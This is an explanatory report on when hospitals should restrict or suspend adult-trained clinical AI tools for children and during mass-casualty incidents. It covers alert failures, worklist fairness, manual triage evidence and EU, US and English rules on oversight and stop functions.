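The mock radiology exams show how reading blanks as "normal" could lead a hospital to miss abnormal X-rays. The tool declined 41 X-rays, of which 15 were abnormal. If the blanks are left out of the calculation, the tool's accuracy is 79.5% and it misses 22 abnormal X-rays. If staff read every blank as normal, missed abnormalities rise to 37 but accuracy falls only to 77.3%, so a hospital that tracked accuracy alone would barely notice the problem.

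Even when a triage tool is running, the absence of a flag may not mean a negative result. AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* reports that in April 2022 the FDA reminded doctors not to use stroke triage software to exclude a blocked brain artery. An Innolitics entry for RADIFY Triage, which checks chest X-rays, states that the tool "does not flag the condition as being absent". Displaying the word "negative" on the screen would mislead users of tools like these.

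The display therefore needs at least four messages:

| Message | What it tells the clinician |
|---|---|
| "Analysed, not flagged" | The tool ran, and a person still has to read the scan |
| "Not run: patient under 18" | The scope rule blocked the tool for this patient |
| "Suspended since 14:10: major incident" | The hospital has turned the tool off, and the fallback applies |
| "No result received" | Nothing has arrived, for whatever reason |

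The record system should show the last message by default and replace it only when something else arrives. During the four-day fault, the outside service was cut off and could not have sent a warning. Sepsis alerts are harder to label because they have no fixed place on the screen where a gap would be visible. A status line at the top of the ward's patient list would solve this.

### A warning nobody reads

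The hospital can also leave the tool on for some patients and show a warning beside the result, but radiologists would soon stop reading a warning that is rarely needed. This is a problem for children aged three to 17, for whom a warning seemed a reasonable option earlier. The Korean chest X-ray tool was wrong on only about one in thirty X-rays of children over two, once heart enlargement was excluded. It would be better to block the tool for babies and warn about older children only on findings that the tool is known to get wrong.

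*Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines alert fatigue as a mental state in which alerts take up so much time and energy that clinicians ignore relevant ones along with the rest. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required staff to check each one, which took nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. The figure of half is one nurse's estimate, and the hospital's owner says it tests its systems rigorously.

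Extra text burdens clinicians most in an emergency. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) asked 12 pediatric diabetes specialists each to lead a team through a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. A chatbot based on GPT-4 and given the treatment guidelines advised each team throughout. On a scale from –3 to +3, the specialists rated it +1.4 for novelty, –1.2 for efficiency and –1.1 for dependability. They found its advice long-winded and had to sift and check it when they were busiest.

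The simulation didn't test the claim in the paper's title, that AI is not ready to lead this kind of care, because a specialist always led. The paper also reports no comparison with teams working without the chatbot and no measure of how well the teams treated the simulated child, so the extra workload is the specialists' own impression. GPT-4 was also an old model by 2026. Even so, if experts found guideline advice a burden during an emergency, they are unlikely to give much attention to a standard warning about a tool's scope.

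A log that records only "warning shown, user clicked OK" makes a useless warning look like a working safeguard. The hospital should also measure how often staff change their decision after a warning and how quickly they close it. If they close 98% of warnings within a second, the warnings aren't working. It also helps to let staff type a reason for dismissing a warning. Five of the 68 faults were found because somebody read the comments clinicians had typed when dismissing an alert. In one case, doctors kept writing that the patient had already received the insulin the alert was suggesting.

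Staff who are tired of warnings may stop using the tool altogether. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, call this the greatest threat to the use of AI in health care. The tool would in effect be suspended without approval, a fallback or an end date, while the software still showed its status as "on".

### A tool that never comes back

Restarting a tool often depends on one person remembering to do it. One hospital in the 68-case collection had an alert recommending flu vaccination that a staff member was supposed to turn on each year when the vaccine arrived. In two separate years that person was on leave, and the alert stayed off. A tool suspended for a mass-casualty incident could also stay off afterward if the person who ordered the suspension has gone home.

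An accidental suspension can last even longer. At Brigham and Women's, an alert for lead testing in two-year-olds stopped working for 850 days. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working, which probably made the gap harder to notice. Wright and colleagues estimate that about 177,000 alerts failed to appear, although many would have been repeats for the same child. They found the fault only when they graphed all 201 active alerts.

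A simple count would catch complete silence quickly. If alerts arrive independently at an average of $\lambda$ a day, the chance of seeing none in $t$ days is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a tool normally sends 40 alerts a day, three hours without one would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A tool that normally sends one a day would have to be silent for about five days before chance was an equally unlikely explanation. Nights are usually quieter, so a real monitor would need a separate baseline for them.

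Settings left over from a suspension are harder to detect because the tool still sends alerts. Suppose a hospital raised the alert threshold during a surge and forgot to lower it afterwards, so that alerts fell from 40 a day to 28. A daily control chart with a limit of three standard errors would flag the drop on only about one day in ten. A weekly count would almost certainly show it in the first week.

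An alert can fail so gradually that nobody notices. In November 2009, Brigham and Women's Hospital changed its record system's internal code for amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, but nobody updated the alert that reminded doctors to test thyroid function. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them, and the number of alerts fell gradually as new patients replaced them. Over the whole period, the alert appeared about 29% less often than expected. A researcher discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration. A monitor that compared each week with the week before would probably have missed the decline, so the baseline should stay fixed until somebody has a reason to change it.

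Staff could run a restart check without waiting for any of these counts. Before the tool goes live again, they could test it with one made-up adult who should trigger an alert and one made-up child whom the rule should block. They should also compare the tool's settings with the latest approved version rather than a copy saved on the day of the suspension, because the hospital may have raised the minimum age or corrected a threshold since then.

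The software should record every change to the settings automatically. Brigham's staff were supposed to log changes to the lead alert by hand, but the log had no entry since 2006. An automatic log showed that somebody had edited the rule, but because of a software fault, nobody could tell when or in what order the edits were made. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. Somebody, apparently by accident, had added conditions on sex and smoking status without specifying any values, so no two-year-old could meet them.

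## When are patients better off with the tool switched off?

A suspension can go exactly as planned and still harm patients, because clinicians may do worse without the tool than they did with it. Switching it off is right only if

$$H_{\text{tool}} > H_{\text{fallback}} + C$$

where $H_{\text{tool}}$ is the expected harm when clinicians use the tool, $H_{\text{fallback}}$ is the expected harm when they work without it, and $C$ is the cost of switching, such as the confusion when nurses wait for alerts that will never come. A tool's accuracy on its own can't settle the question, because both sides of the comparison include the clinicians.

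### A worked example

In this invented example, 1,000 children come to an emergency department and 20 of them are seriously ill. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, the harm score is 20 times the number of missed cases, plus the number of false alarms.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone, ordinary day | 85% | 90% | 3 | 98 | 158 |
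| Clinicians with an adult-trained tool | 87% | 80% | 2.6 | 196 | 248 |
| Clinicians alone, overloaded | 60% | 85% | 8 | 147 | 307 |

On an ordinary day, the children are better off with the tool switched off. The tool finds slightly more of the ill children but doubles the false alarms, so it would be worth using only if a missed case were as bad as about 245 false alarms. When overload makes clinicians perform worse, their score without the tool rises to 307, which is worse than the score with it, so the children are better off with the tool on.

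That result assumes that clinicians using the tool still score 248 when they are overloaded, which is doubtful. They still have to examine the child, enter the readings and decide whether to believe the alert. If overload lowers their sensitivity by 25 percentage points and their specificity by five, as it does without the tool, their score with the tool becomes 397. Switching it off is then better by 90 points, as on the ordinary day. Overload favours the tool only if clinicians lose less accuracy with it than without it.

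Experiments on time pressure give mixed support for that. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which people saw a computer's prediction at the start of a task, and those with less time were worse at moving away from wrong predictions. In another, people saw the recommendation after making a decision, and those with less time were less likely to change it. A hurried clinician might therefore follow a wrong alert or ignore a right one, depending on when it appears. A third experiment is more encouraging, because people under time pressure answered faster when the recommendation came first, with about the same accuracy as when it came later. None of the participants were experts, and the tasks included estimating counts and predicting students' performance.

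The share of patients who are ill matters too. With the ordinary-day accuracy figures, the tool matches the clinicians when 200 of the 1,000 children are ill, because its higher sensitivity matters more as the number of ill children rises. An incident that brings in mostly sick or injured children could exceed that share even if the staff were coping well.

The harm done by the changeover matters most when the suspension is short. On the ordinary day, switching the tool off saves 0.09 points per child. If the changeover does as much harm as one missed case, the suspension has to cover about 220 children before the benefit outweighs that harm. A permanent age rule requires only one changeover, but a hospital that suspends the tool for an evening might see only 40 children in that time.

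### Children at the back of the queue

In its September 2022 memo, the ACR working group on AI for children called worklist software an "immediate threat" in places that treat both children and adults, because a child's scan could wait behind adults' scans. All the imaging triage software that the FDA had cleared by then was for adults only.

Suppose a radiologist takes five minutes to read each scan, and a child's head scan is fourth in line. The radiologist would reach it after 15 minutes. If the software then flags suspected bleeds in five adults further back and moves them ahead, the child waits 40 minutes. The child may have the same kind of bleed, but the software hasn't checked the child's scan for it.

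Specialist hospitals don't protect most children from this. Sammer (2022), in *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology*, reports that just over a quarter of children's CT scans take place in children's hospitals. Sammer, who chaired the working group, also heard of at least a couple of cases in which staff took the missing flag on a child's scan to mean the software had found nothing (*AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, 2022). Those children may have been treated as less urgent, as well as losing their place in the queue.

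Five adults jumping ahead at once is bad luck, so the average delay is a better guide. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, calculate average waits with and without triage software. In the simplest case, with one radiologist and scans that arrive at random, the standard formula for a scan without a flag is

$$W_{\text{unflagged}} = \frac{W}{1-\rho_f}$$

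where $W$ is the average wait when the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, and $\rho_f$ is the share of the radiologist's time that flagged scans take up. The table assumes that the radiologist is busy 90% of the time and that reading times vary randomly around five minutes.

| Share of scans flagged | Average wait, flagged adults | Average wait, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 minutes |
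| 10% | 5 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 40% | 7 minutes | 70 minutes |

On an ordinary day, with 10% of scans flagged, a child waits about four minutes longer because flagged adults' scans are read first. Being unable to get a flag is a much bigger disadvantage for the child, since a flagged adult with the same bleed waits 44 minutes less. Switching the software off for everyone would shorten the child's wait by those four minutes but make each flagged adult wait 40 minutes longer. After an explosion, when many adults have head injuries, being overtaken delays the child by 25 minutes, and the case for switching off is much stronger. It still isn't conclusive, because each flagged adult would wait 38 minutes longer.

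Reordering can't shorten the average wait across all patients, so when some adults wait less, other patients must wait longer. Reordering can do more good than harm overall and still be unfair to children, who wait longer and get none of the benefit.

Findings differ on how much adults gain in practice. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. O’Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, also found that moving suspected bleeds up the list shortened the time to a report. But in a prospective study of nearly 10,000 adult head scans, covered in Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, reports on bleeds took longer with the software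 and radiologists became less accurate. A hospital with similar results would lose nothing by switching the software off for adults or children.

### Keeping the worklist fair

The American College of Radiology asks hospitals to consider the effect on children before they use a tool only on adults, and to check whether children's scans are taking longer to read. That check should include all children's scans, not just those that show a bleed, because a hospital that scans 30 children's heads a month might find only two or three bleeds and would need about a year to collect 30 scans with bleeds.

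The easiest remedy is to limit how many times other scans can overtake a child's. With a limit of two, the child who was fourth in line would start after 25 minutes instead of 40. A limit would also help adults, because the software can miss a bleed in an adult and leave that scan waiting. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) warn in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* that scans with missed findings can wait dangerously long at the end of the list, and they simulated a way to counteract this.

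A hospital could also let the emergency doctor mark a child's scan as urgent and give that mark the same weight as the software's flag. This works if doctors can tell which children need it, but some bleeds cause few symptoms at first. A separate list would keep children's scans from competing with adults' scans, but a radiologist would have to read from it, and in a mass-casualty incident none may be free.

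### Running the brain-bleed tool on older children

The remaining option is to let the software analyse children too, if it works on them. *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, by Joseph Cavallo, Sammer and colleagues, tested this with an Aidoc product that the FDA has cleared for adults. The researchers ran it on 1,996 head scans of patients aged 6 to 17, taken at 21 sites between 2017 and 2022.

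The tool found 162 of the 172 bleeds, a sensitivity of 94.2%, and wrongly flagged 97 of the 1,824 other scans, a specificity of 94.7%. The researchers consider this accuracy comparable to its performance in adults. About a fifth of the false alarms came from streaks in the image and nearly as many from normal anatomy. The tool also found some bleeds that radiologists had missed.

These are good results for a worklist. A false alarm moves other patients back one place in the queue, while a correct flag could shorten the wait for a child with a bleed by most of an hour. If the same tool decided who needed surgery, 97 false alarms would be much more serious.

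The reported sensitivity is probably a little too high, because three radiologists reviewed only the scans on which the software and the original report disagreed, so a bleed that both had missed would count as a normal scan. The study also used old scans, so it can't show whether children would get their reports or treatment sooner.

It included no children under six, and adult tools tend to do worst on babies. A hospital that extended the software to children from age six would leave the youngest waiting behind older children as well as adults. In an interview with Hall (2026), in *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact*, Sammer asks what happens to the patients who still don't get triaged. On this evidence, the best arrangement is probably to run the tool silently on children aged 6 to 17, turn it on for them if it performs as well locally, and have a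 person set the priority of every younger child's scan.

The result doesn't carry over to other adult tools. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* mentions an adult-trained system whose sensitivity was as low as 19% when it screened children's chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Running that system on children would be worse than excluding them, because it would miss about four in five of those with the disease and leave them at the back of the queue, marked as checked by the software.

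### Sorting injured children by hand

In a mass-casualty incident, staff often fall back on a short set of rules for children, which they apply by hand. START, a 1983 American method for adults, checks whether a casualty can walk, is breathing, takes more than 30 breaths a minute, has good circulation and can follow commands. JumpSTART, from 2001, adapts it for children under eight, with breathing limits of 15 and 45 breaths a minute.

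Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021), in *Paediatric major incident triage*, applied 11 such methods to the records of 4,962 injured children in England and Wales. They counted a child as urgent if the child needed a life-saving procedure, such as a breathing tube or emergency surgery, within a few hours. Of the 467 children under four, 151 were urgent and 316 were not. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of children and adds a last row for comparison.

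| Method | Urgent children found | Urgent children missed | Others wrongly rated urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpSTART | 43 | 108 | 25 |
| START | 90 | 61 | 108 |
| British military sieve | 129 | 22 | 256 |
| Rate every child urgent | 151 | 0 | 316 |

START, the adult method, found twice as many urgent children as the version made for children. This is probably partly because healthy toddlers can breathe more than 30 times a minute, so START rates many small children urgent whether or not they are badly hurt. The military sieve uses even lower limits, rating patients urgent if they breathe more than 23 times a minute or have a pulse above 100. Malik and colleagues recommend it because it missed the fewest urgent children, but in this age group it is barely better than rating everybody urgent.

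The choice depends on how much worse it is to miss an urgent child than to raise a false alarm. START identifies 47 more urgent children than JumpSTART but raises 83 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is worse than about two false alarms. If a miss is worse than about 3.4 false alarms, rating everyone urgent is better than using START. A miss is surely that bad in an ordinary emergency department. This is much less obvious when a dozen casualties need the same operating theatre, because another child can die each time a child is wrongly sent ahead.

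Britain has adopted something close to the last row for the youngest children. The NHS's Major Incident Triage Tool, introduced in 2024 after the study by Malik and colleagues, gives top priority to every injured child under two. Jenner and Piscitelli (2024), in *Don’t forget the children*, explain that this simplifies decisions at the scene but could fill children's trauma centres with babies who aren't badly hurt, leaving less room for older children who are. They also warn that the tool tends to overrate children's urgency in general, and call for research on how it affects the flow of patients into hospitals.

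The registry is an imperfect stand-in for an incident. It covers children who stayed in hospital for more than two days, needed intensive care or died there, and only five of those studied had blast injuries. Since it didn't record who could walk, the researchers assumed that nobody could, although these methods normally give walking casualties a low priority. They also left out two-thirds of the children because ambulance readings were missing. Those children had a median age of 3.9, compared with 11.9 for those included, and were about three times as likely to die. The evidence is therefore weakest for the youngest children.

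Even so, these figures are the best argument for keeping AI on during an incident. START's sensitivity and specificity for children aged four to seven were 60.6% and 87.1%, close to the invented figures for overloaded clinicians, so the example wasn't too pessimistic about working without AI. A tool that really achieved 87% sensitivity and 80% specificity on injured children in an incident would be well worth keeping on.

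The poor results of manual triage in children don't show that an untested tool would do better. A model trained on adults could fail on the same children as START, and a nurse might find its output harder to overrule than a card with five questions. The poor results are a reason to test AI on injured children before an incident and to have experienced staff reassess the children when they arrive.

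### Clinicians who have got used to the tool

A fallback can also deteriorate from disuse. A radiologist who has used software to flag bleeds for five years may be worse at finding them unaided than before the hospital bought it. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement by several pediatric imaging societies, lists this loss of skill as a risk of relying too much on AI and recommends regular audits, feedback and training in the ways AI goes wrong. However, the statement doesn't measure how much skill is lost, which is what matters when deciding whether to suspend a tool.

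In the worked example, if the clinicians' specificity stayed at 90%, their sensitivity would have to fall from 85% to below 62.5%, a very large loss, before the children were better off with the tool. A smaller loss could justify keeping a more accurate tool on, and more accurate tools are also the ones clinicians are most likely to rely on.

A sudden incident is a bad time to discover the problem, because the hospital would be taking help away from clinicians when they were busiest. A hospital could reduce the risk by having staff work without the tool on some ordinary days. If it measured their accuracy before introducing the tool and again on those days, it would also know how accurate they still were without it. This concern applies less to children whom the tool has always excluded, because clinicians have kept treating them without it.

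### Hiding the recommendation

A hospital could hide a tool's recommendation and keep showing the patient's information, instead of suspending the whole tool. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this for injured children. They designed a display that gathered a patient's details and vital signs in one place and highlighted abnormal readings. One version also recommended life-saving treatment, such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

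The researchers then gave 35 emergency clinicians from six American health systems 12 written cases, with limited time for each. Every clinician worked on some cases with no AI, some with the information display, and some with the display and a recommendation. No real model was involved, and they deliberately made one in eight recommendations wrong.

In Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, clinicians made the right decision 55.8% of the time without AI, 56.3% when the AI gave them information, and 64.4% when it also gave a recommendation. Only the improvement from no AI to information plus a recommendation was statistically significant. Neither version of the AI slowed the clinicians down.

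Hiding the recommendations would have lost nearly all the benefit. Some clinicians worried that the recommendations would bias them, but on average clinicians relied on them too little. The recommendations were right 87.5% of the time, and anyone who had followed them every time would have done much better than 64.4%. Twelve participants ignored them, and 18 considered them only after deciding for themselves.

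This result is good evidence for leaving an accurate recommendation on the screen, even in an emergency and even if it is sometimes wrong. It is little evidence about an adult-trained tool whose accuracy on children is unknown. Clinicians performed much as they would if they followed the recommendation in about 27% of decisions and used their own judgement in the rest. On that simple model, a recommendation that is right less than 55.8% of the time would make them less accurate, and they would have no easy way to notice.

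An information display can still be worth keeping. After a bombing, a team may be treating several children whose readings are scattered across monitors and paper, and showing those readings on one screen could save time the experiment didn't measure. But highlighting based on adult ranges would mislead staff about a healthy baby, as NEWS2 does, so a hospital that hid the recommendation would also have to turn off the highlighting for young children. If it couldn't, suspending the whole tool would be safer.

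### Switching to a children's version

Where a tool made for children exists, a hospital can avoid the scope problem by using it instead of the adult tool. In the March 2026 interview, Sammer said there were still no triage tools for children. Some children's tools do find fractures, and a trial of one also shows what a hospital loses when the tool is switched off.

ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Pediatric Fracture Detection and Diagnostic Revisions* (2026) reports on 667 patients aged 2 to 18 who had out-of-hours X-rays for suspected fractures at a referral hospital between April and September 2025. Junior doctors made the initial decisions. On alternating days they could use TechCare Kids, Milvue software that labels an X-ray as showing a definite fracture, a possible fracture or no fracture. Two senior pediatric radiologists reviewed every case the next day.

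| Outcome | Without AI (405 examinations) | With AI (262 examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital had to recall the child after a corrected diagnosis | 35 (8.6%) | 15 (5.7%) |
| Correction changed the treatment | 8 (2.0%) | 1 (0.4%) |

The software was accurate, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95.1%. If the differences in the table are real, switching it off would mean about three more recalls and one or two more changes of treatment for every 100 children. But neither difference was statistically significant, and the results are compatible with the software reducing recalls by as much as 63% or increasing them by as much as 19%. The children's length of stay and the junior doctors' confidence hardly changed.

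During the study, faults in the hospital's own systems kept the AI from running on about 16 days, and the researchers counted the children seen on those days in the group without AI. This made the groups unequal. It also weakens the comparison, because the same faults may also have made the doctors' work harder in other ways.

Supporters of children's versions can point out that both outcomes favoured the AI and that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. Sceptics can reply that the study compared the software with no AI, so it can't show that a children's version beats an adult one, and that broken arms and legs are a fairly easy case. The senior radiologists' review probably matters more than either argument when deciding whether to suspend the software. The senior radiologists caught the junior doctors' mistakes within a day whether or not the software was running, so turning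 it off for a night could do only limited harm. The potential harm would be greater at a small hospital with no pediatric radiologist, or at this one during an incident that left the senior radiologists no time for the review.

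## Who is responsible for the decision, and what do the rules require?

Both leaving a tool on and switching it off can harm patients, so someone must be responsible for the decision. Rules in the EU, the US and the UK mostly require the maker to state which patients a tool is for, and leave the hospital to make sure it isn't used on others. None of the rules covered here requires software to exclude children automatically or to stop when a hospital declares an incident. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it will require makers to let staff stop a high-risk system, but for most medical AI that duty starts only in August 2028.

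### Maker, hospital and clinician

The maker decides which patients and purposes the tool is for, tests it, and builds controls such as an age check or a mute function. The hospital connects the tool to its records and scanners, sets the filters and thresholds, trains staff, and monitors the results. The clinician decides what to do for each patient and may disregard the tool's output.

Clinicians, hospitals and makers each depend on the other two. A nurse can ignore an alert but normally can't mute it for the whole ward. A hospital can keep children's scans from reaching a tool but can't add an age check to a closed product. The maker can't know that a bus has crashed near the hospital.

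If an adult tool runs on a child, a reasonable place to start is with whoever could most easily have prevented it:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The label gives a minimum age of 18, but the hospital set no filter | The hospital |
| The label doesn't mention age, and the maker tested only adults | The maker, though the hospital could have asked |
| An update to the maker's platform removed the age filter | The maker, though the hospital could have tested the filter afterwards |
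| A clerk entered a placeholder date that made the child look adult | The hospital, through its registration rules |
| A doctor knew the child's age and relied on the result anyway | The doctor |

A court might divide the blame differently. The case in the second row causes the most trouble in practice, because most labels don't mention age, and the maker and the hospital can each say the other should have raised it.

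### Off-label use needs somebody to choose it

Using a device on patients outside its label is called off-label use. American law generally allows a doctor to use a lawfully marketed device this way, on the theory that the doctor has weighed the risks for that patient. Off-label use can be good practice. For example, a radiologist who used the adult brain-bleed software on a ten-year-old could cite its good results at that age.

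The off-label theory works badly for software that runs by itself. If a filter fails and the software reads a baby's chest X-ray, no doctor has considered whether to use it on that patient. Calling this off-label use would shift responsibility to a radiologist who may not know that the software was built for adults. It is also unclear whether a hospital committee that turns a tool on for every child aged 6 to 17 is making the kind of individual decision that the law protects. The committee would be in a stronger position if it had tested the tool silently on local children and recorded its reasons.

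### A tool left on after a declaration

Labels are less helpful in a mass-casualty incident because they usually describe patients and purposes, not how busy the hospital is. A sepsis alert used on adult casualties after an explosion may be within its label and still be useless. The maker can fairly say that it never tested the tool in those conditions, while the hospital can say that it was not told about this gap in testing.

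The hospital has the weaker case, since only it knew about the incident and had access to the controls. Responsibility can still be unclear within the hospital. Suppose the hospital declares an incident at two in the morning. The duty manager assumes the IT team will mute the alert, the IT team waits for the chief medical officer to approve it, and the nurses assume someone has already done it. The alert stays on even though each of them has behaved sensibly. A written plan prevents this only if it gives one person on duty the authority to act without asking.

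### What the EU will require

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight, as amended in July 2026. Makers must supply high-risk systems that let the people overseeing them decide not to use the system, override its output, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The maker can build these measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out, so a hospital may get a documented procedure instead of a button.

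The Act doesn't define a safe state for a clinical alert. A safe state should at least include a notice that the tool is off, so that staff don't take the absence of alerts as a sign that patients are well.

The European Commission's *Article 15* makes automatic shutdown optional. Systems must be as resilient as possible to faults in their surroundings, and makers "may" achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans. Makers must also state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use. *Article 13*, reproduced on the website RGPD, requires those instructions to be complete, correct and clear.

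The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must follow the tool's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would therefore be in breach if it made a night manager responsible for a tool but didn't let the manager stop it. To the extent that it controls the input data, the hospital must also ensure that the data are relevant and representative for the tool's purpose. This requirement is the nearest thing in the Act to an age limit, because a baby's X-ray is not relevant input for a tool intended for adults.

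Article 26 also requires a hospital to suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it according to the instructions may present a risk. The hospital must then inform the maker or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. This duty is more relevant to a surge, when a hospital may be following the instructions exactly and still have reason to think the tool may be unsafe. A hospital that runs an adult tool on a baby is already in breach before the question of suspension arises, because it is not following the instructions.

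Makers share some responsibility when a hospital uses an adult tool on a child, because under Article 14 oversight should also reduce the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Makers can easily foresee that a general hospital will do this at some point.

### Later dates and a possible way out

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent assessment before sale. For uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they apply from 2 December 2027. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a tool that sorts casualties could face the duties eight months sooner than one that reads X-rays.

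A maker that has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A chest X-ray tool launched in 2027 might therefore never need a stop function. But systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where makers can skip duties in the Act because product law already gives equal protection. The Commission could limit makers' human oversight duties in this way, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26. Hospitals could therefore have to suspend tools even when the Act no longer requires the makers to provide a way to do so.

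The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would simplify medical-device law and amend the list that links the AI Act to product laws. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, neither the stop requirement nor the hospital's duty to suspend would apply to them directly.

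One AI Act duty already applies. Makers and hospitals must take measures to help their staff understand AI, taking into account the people they will use it on. A general hospital should therefore teach staff which of its tools are only for adults. The Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026 by clarifying that employers don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Until 2028, hospitals will depend mainly on medical-device law. It requires the maker's instructions to identify the intended patients and any reasons not to use the device, but it doesn't generally require the software to enforce those limits.

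### Which tools the FDA regulates

In the US, much of what the rules require depends on whether a tool counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets a 2016 law that exempts some decision-support software. An exempt tool needs no FDA clearance and has no FDA label to take a minimum age from. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, according to the law firm Cooley in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

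The rules are less clear for tools used in emergencies, and advisers disagree about what the FDA's January 2026 guidance changed. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* advises that software for time-critical decisions is still a medical device. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* interprets the guidance as dropping time pressure as a factor, which would exempt more software from regulation. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains both readings. The FDA removed time-critical use from its list of tests, but several examples in the guidance still treat such use as a reason to regulate.

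Hardian's reading is the most convincing because it accounts for both the deletion and the examples. Under it, a tool for sorting casualties would probably still be a device. But a maker that wanted to avoid FDA review would have an argument it didn't have under the previous guidance.

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, focuses on what a company should include in its application and labelling, such as results for different groups of patients. FDA guidance is not legally binding. In June 2024 the agency also published principles with its Canadian and British counterparts. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety* cites them as calling for test data that represent the intended patients. A company that intends its tool only for adults can therefore meet that principle without any test data from children.

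### Disclosures inside the record system

A different American rule, dating from late 2023, is more relevant to suspension. It applies to companies that sell certified electronic record systems. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in those systems. Companies must disclose 31 items about how each tool was built, tested and maintained. One item, "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers populations and situations in which the maker advises against using the tool. A company could list children and mass-casualty incidents there.

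Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty covers only tools supplied as part of the certified system. It would apply to a sepsis model that comes with the record system, but not to X-ray software the hospital bought separately. The duty is also only to inform, so a company can warn against using a tool on children and still let the tool run on them.

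*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes HTI-5, a proposal by the federal health-technology office, ASTP/ONC, to remove the disclosure requirements entirely. The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026, so companies still had to disclose out-of-scope uses then. *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the removal would apply as soon as a final rule took effect, although some other parts of HTI-5 would wait until January 2027. Hospitals that rely on the disclosures should save copies now.

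The office argues that its package of changes would cut costs for companies and health care providers. It also cites a lack of proven clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

Whoever writes the hospital's scope rule has the most need for the 31 items of information about a sepsis alert, and needs them only once. The office may be right that few doctors read them while treating a patient. But removing the disclosures would leave hospitals to collect the same facts from each maker separately, while saving companies some work.

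### Hazard logs in England

England has two clinical-safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for its makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a log of hazards, a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable, and a named clinician to oversee safety. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety* mentions both as evidence of compliance that buyers can ask for.

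Neither standard requires a particular control. A hospital might log "adult tool runs on a child" as a hazard and decide that it needs an automatic block, or log "sepsis alert left on in a major incident" and decide that a manual mute is enough. This approach is more flexible than a fixed rule and can cover both problems today, but it fails if nobody thinks of the hazard. A maker that has never considered children is unlikely to log the use of its tool on them as a hazard.

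| Rules | Manual stop | Automatic bypass | Age limit | Warning or information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, mostly from 2028 | Optional | None fixed, but hospitals must follow the maker's | Yes, in the instructions |
| EU medical-device law | No general duty | No | The maker must state the intended patients | Yes |
| US device rules | No general duty | No | No standard way of stating one | Yes, on the label |
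| US record-system disclosures | No | No | No | Yes, unless HTI-5 removes it |
| English safety standards | If the hazard calls for it | If the hazard calls for it | If the hazard calls for it | If the hazard calls for it |

### What pediatric radiologists want from makers and buyers

Professional bodies have asked for more than the law requires. *Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety* (Shelmerdine, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the multi-society statement from six organisations, including the American College of Radiology. They want makers to label tools specifically for children, report performance by age group, sex, ethnicity and region, and renew their licences periodically. They also propose safety ratings modelled on the age ratings for films and video games.

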